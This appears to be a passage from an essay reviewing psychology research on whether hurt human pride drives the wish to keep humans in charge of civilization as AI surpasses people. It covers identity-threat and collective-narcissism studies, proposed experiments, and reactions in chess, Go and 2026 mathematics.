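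Scholars of creativity have also been changing what counts as creative. They usually define creativity as originality combined with effectiveness, and AI now does about as well as people on both. According to *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), some have proposed adding authenticity, which involves drawing on one's own life, values and feelings. Until recently, everything original and effective came from people with lives to draw on, so nobody had to decide whether that mattered. The proposal may therefore be reasonable, even though a cynic would say it changes the standard to exclude AI.

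### Whether people would stop caring about agency

The Chinese experiments create a problem for the pride explanation. If people protect their pride by caring less about whatever machines do well, they should care less about planning and deciding as machines get better at them. Someone who decides that being human is mainly about love and laughter, for example, may be happy to let a computer run the economy. Hurt pride would then weaken the wish for human authorship.

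Santoro and Monin's participants, however, didn't downgrade any attributes. The most likely reason for the difference is that the participants answered different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human, whereas the Chinese participants were asked whether it was more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that robots plan well may move planning towards the robots' end of the scale without thinking that it matters less to people. Even the Chinese participants who had read about capable robots gave an average rating above 4, the midpoint, so they still considered agency more essential for humans.

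*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* offers a different explanation: earlier studies used abilities people have long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, and people would have rated these low whatever they had read. This is only partly convincing, since Santoro and Monin's list also included logic and language. Santoro and Monin also counted morality as distinctively human, while the Chinese experiments counted it as part of the agency that robots might have. If people had become more attached to morality, this would have strengthened the effect in Santoro and Monin's studies and weakened it in the Chinese experiments.

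Even if people come to think agency matters less to being human, they may still want to exercise it. Few people think choosing dinner is the essence of humanity, but most would object if someone else always chose it for them. None of these questionnaires included questions about authority.

Changing their view of what makes us human could also give people a new argument for human authorship. Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on having beliefs, desires and relationships. Someone who thinks these make us human could argue that only beings who have them should choose a civilization's goals. In that case pride would support human authorship after all, but indirectly.

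People's response may also change over time. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* warns that redefining humanity may stop working if robots can imitate everything about people, and that hostility to the technology may follow. People might therefore keep redefining humanity around what machines can't yet imitate, then start to resist when nothing is left.

Losing control may also affect people differently from losing distinctiveness. Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015), in *Striving for group agency*, tested whether people who feel less in control of their own lives seek control through groups. In their first study, with 93 people, a threat to personal control made participants identify more strongly with groups that work together towards a goal, but not with looser groups. By analogy, a clerk who feels that software is taking over his working life might want humanity to act together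 more, and so become keener on human authorship. Learning that AI can do his job may make him feel both less special and less in control, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

This makes the pride explanation flexible, perhaps too flexible. If it can predict either more or less interest in human authorship, its defenders need to say in advance which they expect and from whom.

### Denying the rival's ability

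*Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also considered it less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The paper concludes that rating AI art lower appears to protect a shaken belief in human uniqueness.

But someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that only humans can be creative ought to rate AI art as less creative, whether or not it hurts her pride. People also learn from a label how the work was made, and that can affect their admiration without threatening their pride. We admire someone who runs a marathon more than someone who covers the same route by taxi, for example. To show that pride was responsible, an experimenter would have to reassure some of the believers about human worth and see whether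 they then rated the art more favorably.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster reporting ten studies, links rivalry to denial more directly. Zero-sum beliefs, meaning the belief that whatever AI gains, people lose, made people more averse to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity. People responded by denying that the AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior to people and when humans and AI shared the task, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

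The role of superiority is good evidence that rank matters to some people. The role of danger is harder to interpret. People may be glad to let a robot clear landmines because nobody's pride depends on that job, or just because they want to avoid being killed or injured.

Zero-sum beliefs can also be true. Only one party can come first, and an AI that sets interest rates takes that decision away from a committee of economists. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, ask whether people think they lose autonomy when machines gain it. Someone who thinks so has a reason to resist even if she doesn't mind being less intelligent than the machine. Wang's studies are about adopting AI, and people can refuse to use a product for many reasons unrelated to who runs the country.

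### Identity, jobs and safety

A robot that outperforms people may threaten their sense of being special as well as their jobs or lives. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured these two kinds of threat separately. They showed 311 Americans versions of a fake documentary about four minutes long. Some saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes that copies its engineer's appearance. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. The robot and a narrator said either that such robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, or that they could do these things better than people.

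Hearing that robots outperform humans made people feel more threatened only when the robot was the android, and both kinds of threat then rose by similar amounts. People told that the android outperformed humans were also less willing to support robotics research, averaging 5.12 on a ten-point scale against 5.94 for those told only that it could do the tasks. With NAO, support was slightly higher when the robot was described as superior, but this difference could easily be chance.

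Rank mattered in this experiment only when the winning robot looked human, whereas a simple version of the pride explanation would predict that losing to either robot hurts. The claim that robots outperform people may have been too weak to hurt anyone, since chess programs had been beating grandmasters for years and people aren't especially proud of lifting weights. Still, this is one of the few experiments to vary anything like rank.

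The people who felt more threatened were less supportive of research. Support had a correlation of −0.45 with threats to jobs and safety and −0.30 with threats to identity, and the two kinds of threat correlated with each other at 0.65. These figures imply that among people equally worried about jobs and safety, identity threat had almost no correlation with support (about −0.01). Among people with equal identity threat, worry about jobs and safety was still clearly correlated with support (about −0.35). Identity could matter more than this suggests, because if feeling less special makes people more fearful about their safety, the calculation leaves out some of its influence.

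Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested something closer to authorship by varying whether robots could disregard human commands. American participants watched a video of robots that either had this ability or could only follow commands. They saw the robots that could disobey as a greater threat to identity, as well as to jobs and safety, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition, but the threat to jobs and safety was often the stronger factor.

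Disobedience increased identity threat, although the experiment presented the robots as harder to control, not as cleverer. A high score on an identity-threat questionnaire is therefore not necessarily a sign of hurt at losing first place. However, a robot that can ignore orders may seem more like a person, so blurred boundaries could explain the result too.

In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second clip of a basketball going through a hoop. People who thought AI had made the clip reported more identity threat than people who thought a professional had filmed it, but they did not reliably report more threat to jobs and safety. Some participants saw an AI clip in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim. If people feel threatened because AI is outdoing them, this mistake should have reduced the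 threat, but it made no clear difference.

| Study | What varied | Threat to identity | Threat to jobs and safety | Which threat was more closely tied to rejecting the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogeeswaran and colleagues, android | Robots outperform people | Rose (d = 0.43) | Rose (d = 0.41) | Jobs and safety, across both robots |
| Yogeeswaran and colleagues, NAO | Robots outperform people | No clear change | No clear change | Jobs and safety, across both robots |
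| Złotowski and colleagues | Robots can disobey | Rose | Rose | Jobs and safety, in most analyses |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | AI made the video | Rose (d of about 0.5) | No clear change | Neither, after allowing for anxiety about dealing with AI |

The last study measured whether people intended to use AI, which is weak evidence of what they would oppose politically. The two threats were also so closely correlated (0.80) that their effects are hard to separate in a sample of 138.

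Together, these results suggest that identity is one reason people reject robots, but not the main one. Nijssen, Damen and two colleagues (2020) used pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots and again found that a blurred line between people and machines helps to explain why humanlike robots seem threatening. This is better evidence that people want to be distinct from machines than that they want to rank above them.

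### Machines that change how people see each other

A humanlike machine can lower people's opinion of other people without hurting their own pride. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people start to put machines and humans in the same category. Because people see the machine as having less of a mind than a person, grouping the two makes them think less of humans.

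In one experiment, 451 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour, then rated humans in general on traits such as being mechanical and cold. Dancing made the robot seem to have more of a mind, and people who watched it saw humans as slightly less human than those who watched parkour did (3.32 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale of dehumanization). When the description added that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, the result reversed, and the dancing group dehumanized humans less (2.83 against 3.16). A robot with obviously superhuman abilities no longer seemed to belong in the same category as people, and the contrast made people seem more human.

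The type of ability also mattered. In an experiment with 651 people, an AI therapist that responded to emotions led participants to see humans as less human, while an AI that made medical diagnoses did not. In another, 280 people read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then learned about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they would receive if they won a draw. Of those who read that AI was good at understanding emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

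Kim and McGill considered hurt pride as an explanation and found little support for it, since the reversal remained when they controlled for how threatened people felt by Atlas. This suggests that people can fall behind a machine in some ability without thinking less of humanity. But being worse at seeing X-rays is easy to accept, just as most of us don't mind that dogs have a better sense of smell. Being worse at reasoning might be harder to accept.

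Someone who has come to see other people as rather mechanical may also see less reason to insist that people, and not machines, decide the future. That would be the opposite of the effect the pride explanation predicts. This is speculation, because the effects in these experiments were fairly small and Kim and McGill measured how people treat employees.

### Questions about who should govern

Most of these experiments measured attitudes toward human traits, works of art or the use of a product. Someone can consider love the essence of humanity, dislike AI paintings and refuse to use a chatbot without having a view about who should decide the main course of civilization. Measures of support for research come a little closer to that question, and measures of support for bans come closer still.

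Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked 2,702 Americans about AI bans in four experiments. In the first, some participants read that Corion, an imaginary AI assistant, turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its mathematics and decided to read about wind instead. Others read that Corion could do nothing until somebody switched it on. Reading about the independent Corion made people see AI as more harmful (d = 0.28) but didn't reliably increase their support for banning advanced AI (d = 0.12).

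In the second experiment, participants read about a version of Corion that either enjoyed the breeze or felt nothing. The version with feelings increased perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30). This fits the idea that people defend the traits they consider most human. But participants may also have thought it wrong to create something that can suffer, and those who read about the version with feelings were more willing to say that fairness applies to AI.

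Corion governed only itself, so these experiments don't show what people would think of an AI that governed them. *Suspicious of AI?* deals more directly with power. In four studies with 1,897 people, those who saw AI as more autonomous were more inclined to believe that the authorities would use it to oppress humanity, or that AI would do so itself. A perceived threat to society accounted for most of this link. These people fear how power will be used, and they might fear a secret police force in the same way even if its members were unintelligent.

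### An experiment on rank and authorship

No experiment described here varies humanity's rank separately from who governs and then asks who ought to govern. Such an experiment could use four versions of a story about a country in 2040 with a national AI. In two versions, the AI outperforms the best human experts at every intellectual task, and in the other two it is about as capable as a junior civil servant. In one version of each pair, elected politicians make the country's main decisions and can ignore the AI's advice, while in the other the AI makes the decisions and nobody can overrule it. These versions match the four cases that separate rank from authorship, except that the case of lost authorship without lost rank now has an AI ruler.

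Each version should report the same incomes, employment and safety record. Otherwise participants might object to the AI because they expect it to make them poorer. The experimenter would also need to ask participants how good they think the decisions are, because they may not believe that a genius and a junior civil servant would govern equally well.

Participants would rate how much they object to the arrangement, from 0 to 100. If *R* is 1 when the AI is superior and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 when the AI governs and 0 otherwise, the average objection is:

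objection = *a* + *bR* + *cA* + *dRA*

Here *b* is how much people mind a superior AI that leaves humans in charge, and *c* is how much they mind being governed by a mediocre AI. *d* (not the effect size) is how much more they mind being governed when the AI is superior.

Suppose the average objection is 20 when a mediocre AI advises politicians, 25 when a superior AI advises them, 60 when a mediocre AI governs and 66 when a superior AI governs. Then *b* is 5, *c* is 40 and *d* is 1. People would mind losing rank a little and losing authorship much more, but losing rank would barely affect how much they wanted authorship. If the pride explanation is right, *d* should be clearly above zero. If people stop caring about agency once machines have more of it, *d* should be negative. It could also be negative because people trust a cleverer ruler more, which is another reason to ask about the quality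 of the decisions.

A positive *d* wouldn't settle the matter either, since people may fear a brilliant ruler more than a dull one because it would be harder to remove. Participants should therefore also answer separate questions about identity, about jobs and safety, and about whether it bothers them that humans are no longer the cleverest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of a fifth of a standard deviation, the experimenter would need about 3,100 people, far more than took part in any single experiment whose size is given above.

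Reading a paragraph about 2040 may not hurt anybody's pride, so a second version could make the loss of rank more personal. Participants would spend ten minutes on difficult puzzles, then see the score of an AI that had done either much better or slightly worse than they had. The group would then have some money to give to charity, and each person could give up part of their payment to have the group, rather than the AI, decide where it went. If people paid more for a group vote when the AI had done much better than them than when it had done slightly worse, even though they expected it to choose equally well and do no harm in either case, hurt pride would be a natural explanation.

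## Surveys of attachment to humanity and of reasons for keeping humans in charge

Until somebody runs such an experiment, surveys offer an easier test. If hurt pride makes people want human authorship, those who are touchiest about humanity's standing should want it most. But people can be strongly attached to a group without being touchy about it. Two football fans can love their club equally, yet one laughs when a stranger calls it useless and the other starts a fight. Asking people only how proud they are of being human wouldn't reveal this difference.

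### Touchy and secure attachment

Psychologists call touchy attachment to a group collective narcissism. Golec de Zavala's *How psychological research on collective narcissism came to be* defines it as the belief that others do not sufficiently recognize the exaggerated greatness of one's own group. She and three colleagues published the standard questionnaire, the Collective Narcissism Scale, in 2009. Cichocka's *Understanding Defensive and Secure In-group Positivity* (2016) lists its nine items. Respondents think of a group they belong to and rate statements such as "My group deserves special treatment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Another item is about getting angry when others criticize the group. The team adapted items from questionnaires about individual narcissism, for example by changing a statement about insisting on the respect one is due into a statement about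 the respect one's group is due.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that eight of the scale's nine items fall into two clusters, one about entitlement to authority and special treatment and the other about sensitivity to criticism and lack of recognition. The difference matters for AI because a person might think humanity deserves special treatment without feeling that anyone has failed to appreciate it.

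Secure identification is a confident attachment to a group, and it does not depend on others' recognition. As Cichocka explains, researchers have mostly had to measure it indirectly. They ask ordinary questions about attachment, such as whether people feel strong ties to other Poles, and then statistically remove whatever the answers share with collective narcissism.

### Why researchers need both scores

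Researchers have to separate attachment to a group from narcissism about it, because people who are attached to a group also tend to be somewhat narcissistic about it. *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles* gives correlations between narcissism and satisfaction with the group that range from 0.31 to 0.63. If attached people turn out to be hostile to outsiders, the cause may be the attachment or the narcissism that often comes with it.

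A regression that includes both scores can separate them. Suppose a researcher has standardized every score, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the correlation of narcissism with hostility *r*1y, the correlation of attachment with hostility *r*2y, and the correlation between narcissism and attachment *r*12. Narcissism's coefficient is then:

(*r*1y − *r*12 × *r*2y) / (1 − *r*12²)

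Swapping *r*1y and *r*2y gives the coefficient for attachment.

In a hypothetical example, narcissism and attachment correlate at 0.6, narcissism correlates with hostility at 0.3, and attachment correlates with hostility at 0.1. In a regression that includes both, narcissism's standardized coefficient is (0.3 − 0.06) / 0.64 = 0.375, and attachment's is (0.1 − 0.18) / 0.64 = −0.125. So among equally narcissistic people, the more attached ones are slightly less hostile, even though more attached people are slightly more hostile overall. The raw correlation of 0.1 is the sum of attachment's coefficient (−0.125) and the part that comes from attached people being more narcissistic (0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225).

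Real data can look much like this. Cichocka, Marta Marchlewska and two colleagues had 96 Polish students read that Europe remembers the fall of the Berlin Wall as the end of communism and overlooks Poland's elections of June 1989. The students then rated their belief that foreigners were conspiring against Poles. This belief correlated at 0.54 with national narcissism and 0.20 with a measure of attachment to Poland, and the narcissism and attachment scores correlated at 0.61. The formula turns these figures into coefficients of about 0.67 for narcissism and −0.21 for attachment. The raw correlation of 0.20 could be misread as showing that attachment to Poland makes people slightly more prone to this belief, when attachment predicts less of it once narcissism is held constant.

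This method can give misleading results in small samples, because when the two scores correlate at 0.6, the uncertainty about each coefficient is 25% larger than it would be if they were unrelated. Cichocka adds that secure and narcissistic attachment may coexist in one person, which makes it hard to call anyone a secure identifier. The results describe tendencies, and most are correlations, which don't establish causes.

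### Hostility, criticism and loyalty

Collective narcissism predicts hostility to other groups, though *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Predict Opposite Attitudes Toward Refugees* puts the average link at only small to medium. The link is clearest after an insult. In one of the experiments Cichocka reviews, 108 Americans read an interview in which a British student described Americans as either "materialistic and arrogant" or "friendly and optimistic". After the insult, Americans higher in collective narcissism were more eager to hurt or humiliate British people. They were not more eager after the praise, and the insult didn't turn them against New Zealanders. Secure identification did not predict this kind of retaliation.

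When a group is criticized, its members can also disagree about what would help it. *National narcissism in politics and public understanding of science* (Cislak and Cichocka, 2023) describes how Poles reacted when French president Emmanuel Macron encouraged environmental activists to protest against Poland's opposition to the Green Deal. Those high in national narcissism were more likely to want a formal diplomatic protest and an apology from the French embassy, while those high in secure identification prioritized measures such as a law supporting renewable energy.

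Collective narcissists are often disloyal to their own group. In a representative Polish survey, people high in national narcissism were more willing to leave the country forever if they could earn more abroad, while people high in secure identification were less willing. Employees who were narcissistic about their company were more likely to use their colleagues for personal gain or to misbehave at work, for instance by falsifying receipts. Research by Mikey Biddlestone's team, reported in The Psychologist, found that collective narcissists are more willing to conspire against members of their own group. *A Small Price to Pay* links national narcissism to willingness to sacrifice fellow members to defend the group's image.

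If people feel the same way about humanity, narcissism may be an unreliable source of support for human authorship. A narcissist cares a lot about how his group looks, so an AI government that publicly honored its human inventors might satisfy him. A securely attached person would be more likely to ask what had happened to the people. She could want humans to govern themselves much as a Dane can want Denmark to govern itself without believing it is the greatest country on earth.

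Even if narcissists turned out to want human authorship more than other people, their narcissism may not be the cause. When Cichocka and her colleagues asked Americans to remember bad experiences, those who recalled ones they couldn't control scored higher on national narcissism than those who recalled ones they could. In a survey of 398 Poles, low personal control also predicted higher narcissism six weeks later, while narcissism did not predict later control. If software starts setting a worker's shifts, the loss of control could therefore make him more narcissistic about humanity and also lead him to object to AI authorship. Narcissism would then be correlated with opposition to AI authorship, but soothing the worker's pride might not change his mind.

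### Who denies humanity its recognition?

Collective narcissism needs an audience. A Polish nationalist can complain that Germans don't appreciate Poland, but it is less clear who fails to appreciate humanity. Dogs seem fairly impressed, and nobody has heard from aliens. Some of the scale's items become strange when the group is a species:

| Item, reworded for humanity | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
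| Humanity deserves special treatment | Little, though the respondent may be thinking of animals instead of machines |
| I won't be satisfied until humanity gets the recognition it deserves | There is no obvious outsider to give the recognition |
| It makes me angry when others criticize humanity | Nearly all the critics are human |
| Other groups should be quicker to recognize humanity's authority | It comes close to asking whether humans should be in charge |
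| The world would be much better if humanity had a major say in it | Humanity already has one, and agreeing is close to wanting human authorship |

The items about authority and having a major say cause the most trouble for a test of the pride explanation. Somebody who wants human authorship purely because she fears AI would probably agree with both, and so score as more narcissistic. The survey would then show a link between narcissism and the wish for human authorship partly because the narcissism items also measure that wish.

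AI could become the outsider that humanity lacks if people came to see it as a group with opinions about them. For now, insults to humanity are most likely to come from other people, such as executives who compare its future to the life of a pet Labrador. Since collective narcissists retaliate against whoever insulted them, this version of the pride explanation predicts more anger at the executives than at the machines. An AI far cleverer than people might provoke very little anger if it were always polite about it.

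Collective narcissism may also rise without a slight, however. In Guerra, Golec de Zavala and colleagues' *A case of mistaken identity* (2026), it rose when somebody mistook people's group for a historical rival, a kind of distinctiveness threat that undermines the group's uniqueness. AI could pose a similar threat. A novelist whose readers insist that a chatbot wrote her book may become more defensive about humanity, even if nobody has said that the chatbot writes better. But people have no long history of rivalry with chatbots, and the effect in the study may have depended on such a history.

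### Identification with all humanity

Another questionnaire, the Identification With All Humanity scale, already treats humanity as the group. Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown published it in 2012. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) defines this identification as a bond with, and concern for, people all over the world. Respondents answer nine questions about each of several groups, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers about "people all over the world" make up the score. According to *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, some questions measure a bond, such as how often respondents call the group "we", and others measure concern, such as how much they want to help when its members are in need.

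Scientific American's *A Question for the Holiday Season* describes the ten studies behind the scale. High scorers were more committed to universal human rights, more willing to help others and better informed about international aid. They also tended to be more neurotic, which McFarland's team hadn't expected. Hamer and McFarland add that high scorers are less prone to blind patriotism and less likely to dehumanize other groups.

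Like secure identification, a high score on the scale doesn't require thinking that humans are superior or underappreciated. But the scale was designed to distinguish people who care about everyone from people who care mainly about their own nation, not to measure attitudes toward machines. A high scorer who believed that an AI would end poverty sooner than any parliament could even favour AI authorship out of concern for people all over the world.

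Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, used the scale to test whether people with more experience of AI feel more attached to humanity. Among 806 Chinese adults, the correlation was 0.30. In a further study of 981 people, AI experience still predicted identification after the analysis controlled for age, education and several other differences (standardized coefficient 0.14). Agreement that AI will replace almost all jobs also predicted identification (0.14), but the strongest predictor was the belief that AI is humanlike and close to human ability (0.21).

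One would expect this if people unite as a rival approaches. But Wang and Peng's score was each person's identification with humanity *minus* their identification with China, so a high score could mean strong feelings about humanity or weak feelings about China. In their unpublished figures, average identification with China rose from 37.9 to 41.4 between January and June 2020, as Covid-19 spread, while identification with humanity stayed about the same. The score therefore fell, although people had not become less attached to humanity. People who know a lot about AI may also be more cosmopolitan, and over a quarter of the 981 participants had studied AI.

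Experiments give better evidence that machines can bring people together. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. In one, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their child's spouse, their boss, their doctor, a politician or a military commander. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles, and they rated the human candidates about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. This may show a new sense of human solidarity, or only that people rate any human more favorably when comparing them with a robot.

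In another study, 729 people handed out bonuses in an imaginary community. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when all the workers were human, but only $1.29 less when some were robots. A later study measured solidarity more directly by asking 607 people to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed their closeness to humanity. Those who had read that robots might soon marry people, take their jobs and run for office felt closer to humanity, and this closeness accounted for much of their greater warmth towards other groups.

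The effects were small, with an average *d* of 0.26, and in one study writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. Robots can also divide people in practice, even if they make people feel more united in an experiment. Jackson and colleagues found that across 37 nations, explicit prejudice had increased more where automation had been fastest. This was partly because unemployment had risen, and people who lose their jobs to machines may blame immigrants.

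None of this required hurt pride, because people can notice what they have in common when something very different appears, just as two English strangers may become friends when they meet in a village in Peru. If that sense of commonality leads people to want humans in charge, it is closer to secure identification than to a narcissistic wound.

### The survey that would help

No published survey seems to have measured both collective narcissism about humanity and attitudes to AI. The closest is *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 296 Polish students on their belief in human uniqueness, their anxiety about interacting with AI, and their attitudes to AI as a co-worker. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were somewhat less favourable to AI (a correlation of −0.225),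 but anxiety was much more closely linked to their attitudes (−0.562).

Belief in human uniqueness and anxiety also correlated with each other, at 0.495. Applying the regression formula again gives coefficients of about −0.60 for anxiety and 0.07 for uniqueness, the second of which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Among equally anxious students, those who thought humans were special were no less willing to work with AI. Believing in human uniqueness could still matter if it makes people anxious. It also isn't narcissism, since someone can think humans are unique without caring whether others recognize it.

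Sikorski and colleagues also asked whether AI would surpass human intellectual abilities in the students' lifetimes. They left this question out of their final scale because the answers didn't group with those about whether AI is useful and morally acceptable at work. So whether students expected AI to overtake humans intellectually seems to have been largely separate from whether they welcomed it as a colleague. However, the question covered only what students expected, and they may have expected to be overtaken without liking it.

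A better survey would combine the Identification With All Humanity scale with a narcissism scale for humanity that leaves out the items about authority and having a major say. It would name the outsider judging humanity, for instance by asking whether it bothers people when AI developers underestimate humans. It would then ask about rank and authorship separately, and measure fear of harm, trust in AI and feelings about a wise human autocrat.

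If narcissism and attachment again correlated at 0.6, the survey would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.1. The pride explanation would gain support if narcissism predicted the wish for human authorship among people who were equally attached to humanity, afraid of AI and averse to autocrats. If attachment predicted the wish and narcissism didn't, the wish would look more like ordinary patriotism on a larger scale. Repeating the survey a year later would help show whether narcissism came before the wish or followed a loss of control.

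### What people say about AI in charge

Surveys suggest that people dislike the idea of AI making political decisions. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey, asked 1,100 people to evaluate things AI might do within ten years. The average rating was −50.2% for AI making political decisions, −45.8% for AI that humans can no longer control, and −43.3% for AI administering justice. The fifteen statements rated worst also covered crime, surveillance, warfare, loneliness, and hiring and firing, but none was about AI being more intelligent than people.

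Respondents rated AI destroying humanity (−43.4%) slightly better than AI making political decisions. Few people can really prefer extinction, so perhaps respondents found it too far-fetched to take seriously, or were rating how uneasy each phrase made them. Either way, the ratings show that people oppose AI in politics but are a poor guide to how strongly they oppose it.

One small survey, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), did include a statement about rank. It asked 60 Chinese and 52 German participants how they valued various futures. On average, they were mildly positive about AI being ahead of humans in its abilities (12.5% in China and 6.7% in Germany) but negative about AI supervising their private lives (−25.0% and −63.6%). Taken at face value, this counts against the pride explanation, because participants disliked the idea of being watched but didn't much mind being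 outclassed. However, the samples were tiny, and the published averages are arithmetically possible only if each person rated just some of the statements. Participants may also have taken "ahead in its abilities" to describe a better tool, such as a calculator, rather than something that outranks them.

None of these surveys asked people to explain in their own words why humans should stay in charge, so the results can't show how often people would mention status alongside safety, jobs, trust or accountability. Open-ended answers would be more informative but would need interpretation. For example, "I don't want a machine telling me what to do" could express hurt pride, a love of freedom or a worry that nobody could remove the machine from its role.

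Pride could still be a motive even if hardly anyone mentioned status. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people who object to AI authorship do so out of pride. Of these, 5% would admit it in an open-ended answer, while 1% of the other objectors would mention status for some other reason. If a respondent doesn't mention status, the chance that pride motivates her falls only from 50% to 49%. If she does mention it, the chance rises to 83%.

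Pollsters can estimate how common an embarrassing motive is without asking anyone to admit to it. They could give half the respondents three ordinary reasons for keeping humans in charge, give the other half the same three plus "I don't want humans to come second", and ask everyone only how many of the reasons apply to them. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, the extra reason would apply to about 30% of people. This method would still miss motives that people hide from themselves. For these, it would be more useful to test whether people who are more easily offended want human authorship more, whatever reasons they give.

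## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines took the lead

Surveys and experiments mostly ask people to imagine that machines have overtaken them, but this has already happened to chess players, Go players and, since 2026, mathematicians. If people play chess or Go or do mathematics mainly because humans are the best at it, they should have lost interest once a machine was better.

### Chess since 1997

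Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He suggested that a human player had secretly helped the machine, which looks like the kind of hurt pride that makes people deny a rival's ability. But he kept playing, and was still the world's highest-rated player when he retired in 2005. In 2016, after going over the games with modern chess programs, he said he had come to respect the Deep Blue team more and to think less of his own play.

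Other people didn't lose interest in chess either. The website Chess.com opened in 2007, a few months after a program on an ordinary PC beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik. It passed 100 million accounts in December 2022. Between March and August 2020, people watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, four times as many as in the previous six months.

The number of accounts is an imperfect measure of the number of players, and chess also benefited from the pandemic and from a popular Netflix series about a chess prodigy. Nobody knows how many people would play if computers were still bad at chess. But most of the newcomers started playing after phones could beat any human, so they can't have been attracted by a human lead over computers.

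Most chess players never had any chance of being the best, so chess is a good test of whether people need their species to come first. It is weaker evidence about people who were at the top themselves.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Lee Sedol was one of the strongest Go players in history when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat him by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

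Lee's statement is a very clear example of how losing first place can take away someone's reason for doing something. He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with Korea's professional Go association. He also told The New York Times in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game, so he may have lost a pleasure as well as his rank. But almost everyone else who played Go in 2015 had kept playing even though they could not beat Lee.

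The Go professionals who kept playing got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. They also checked whether anyone in the records had made the same move in the same sequence before. After superhuman programs arrived, players' decisions improved markedly, and new moves became more common and were more often good.

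Some of these moves, though new to the records, may have come from programs, because a professional can find a move with a program at home and play it in a tournament the next day. The study therefore can't show how much of the new creativity was the players' own. The players did keep working at a game they could no longer hope to play best, but they also earned their living from it.

### What mathematicians lost in 2026

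On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of heavy computing on each one it solved. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted about three famous problems solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

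Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the proof to Move 37, a move against Lee that astonished the experts watching. Aaronson (2026) had already conceded in September that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. Many of his colleagues have since written about how this feels, and their accounts mix several reactions.

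Pride certainly gets hurt, but the hurt tends to be personal. Aaronson passes on a joke by Omer Reingold, a computer scientist at Stanford. When AI came for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, Reingold said nothing because he had never worked on them. He realized that things were serious when it came for a problem in his own field. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes mixed feelings about an AI improving on some of the work he was proudest of. Both examples fit Freud's remark about ideas that touch people individually. They count against the view that people are hurt on behalf of the species, because AI beat the species at Navier–Stokes too.

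Since about 2009, Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly the claim that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October results included a proof, and the couple's nine-year-old son told her that she had got "cooked". Aaronson thought she was probably feeling every emotion at once. He mentions as consolations that the conjecture had turned out to be true, as she had always believed when many colleagues doubted it, and that everyone in the field was now in the same position.

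That second consolation, that all the other humans have been overtaken too, comforts somebody who compares herself with her colleagues, but it would not comfort somebody grieving for humanity's rank.

### Purpose and livelihood

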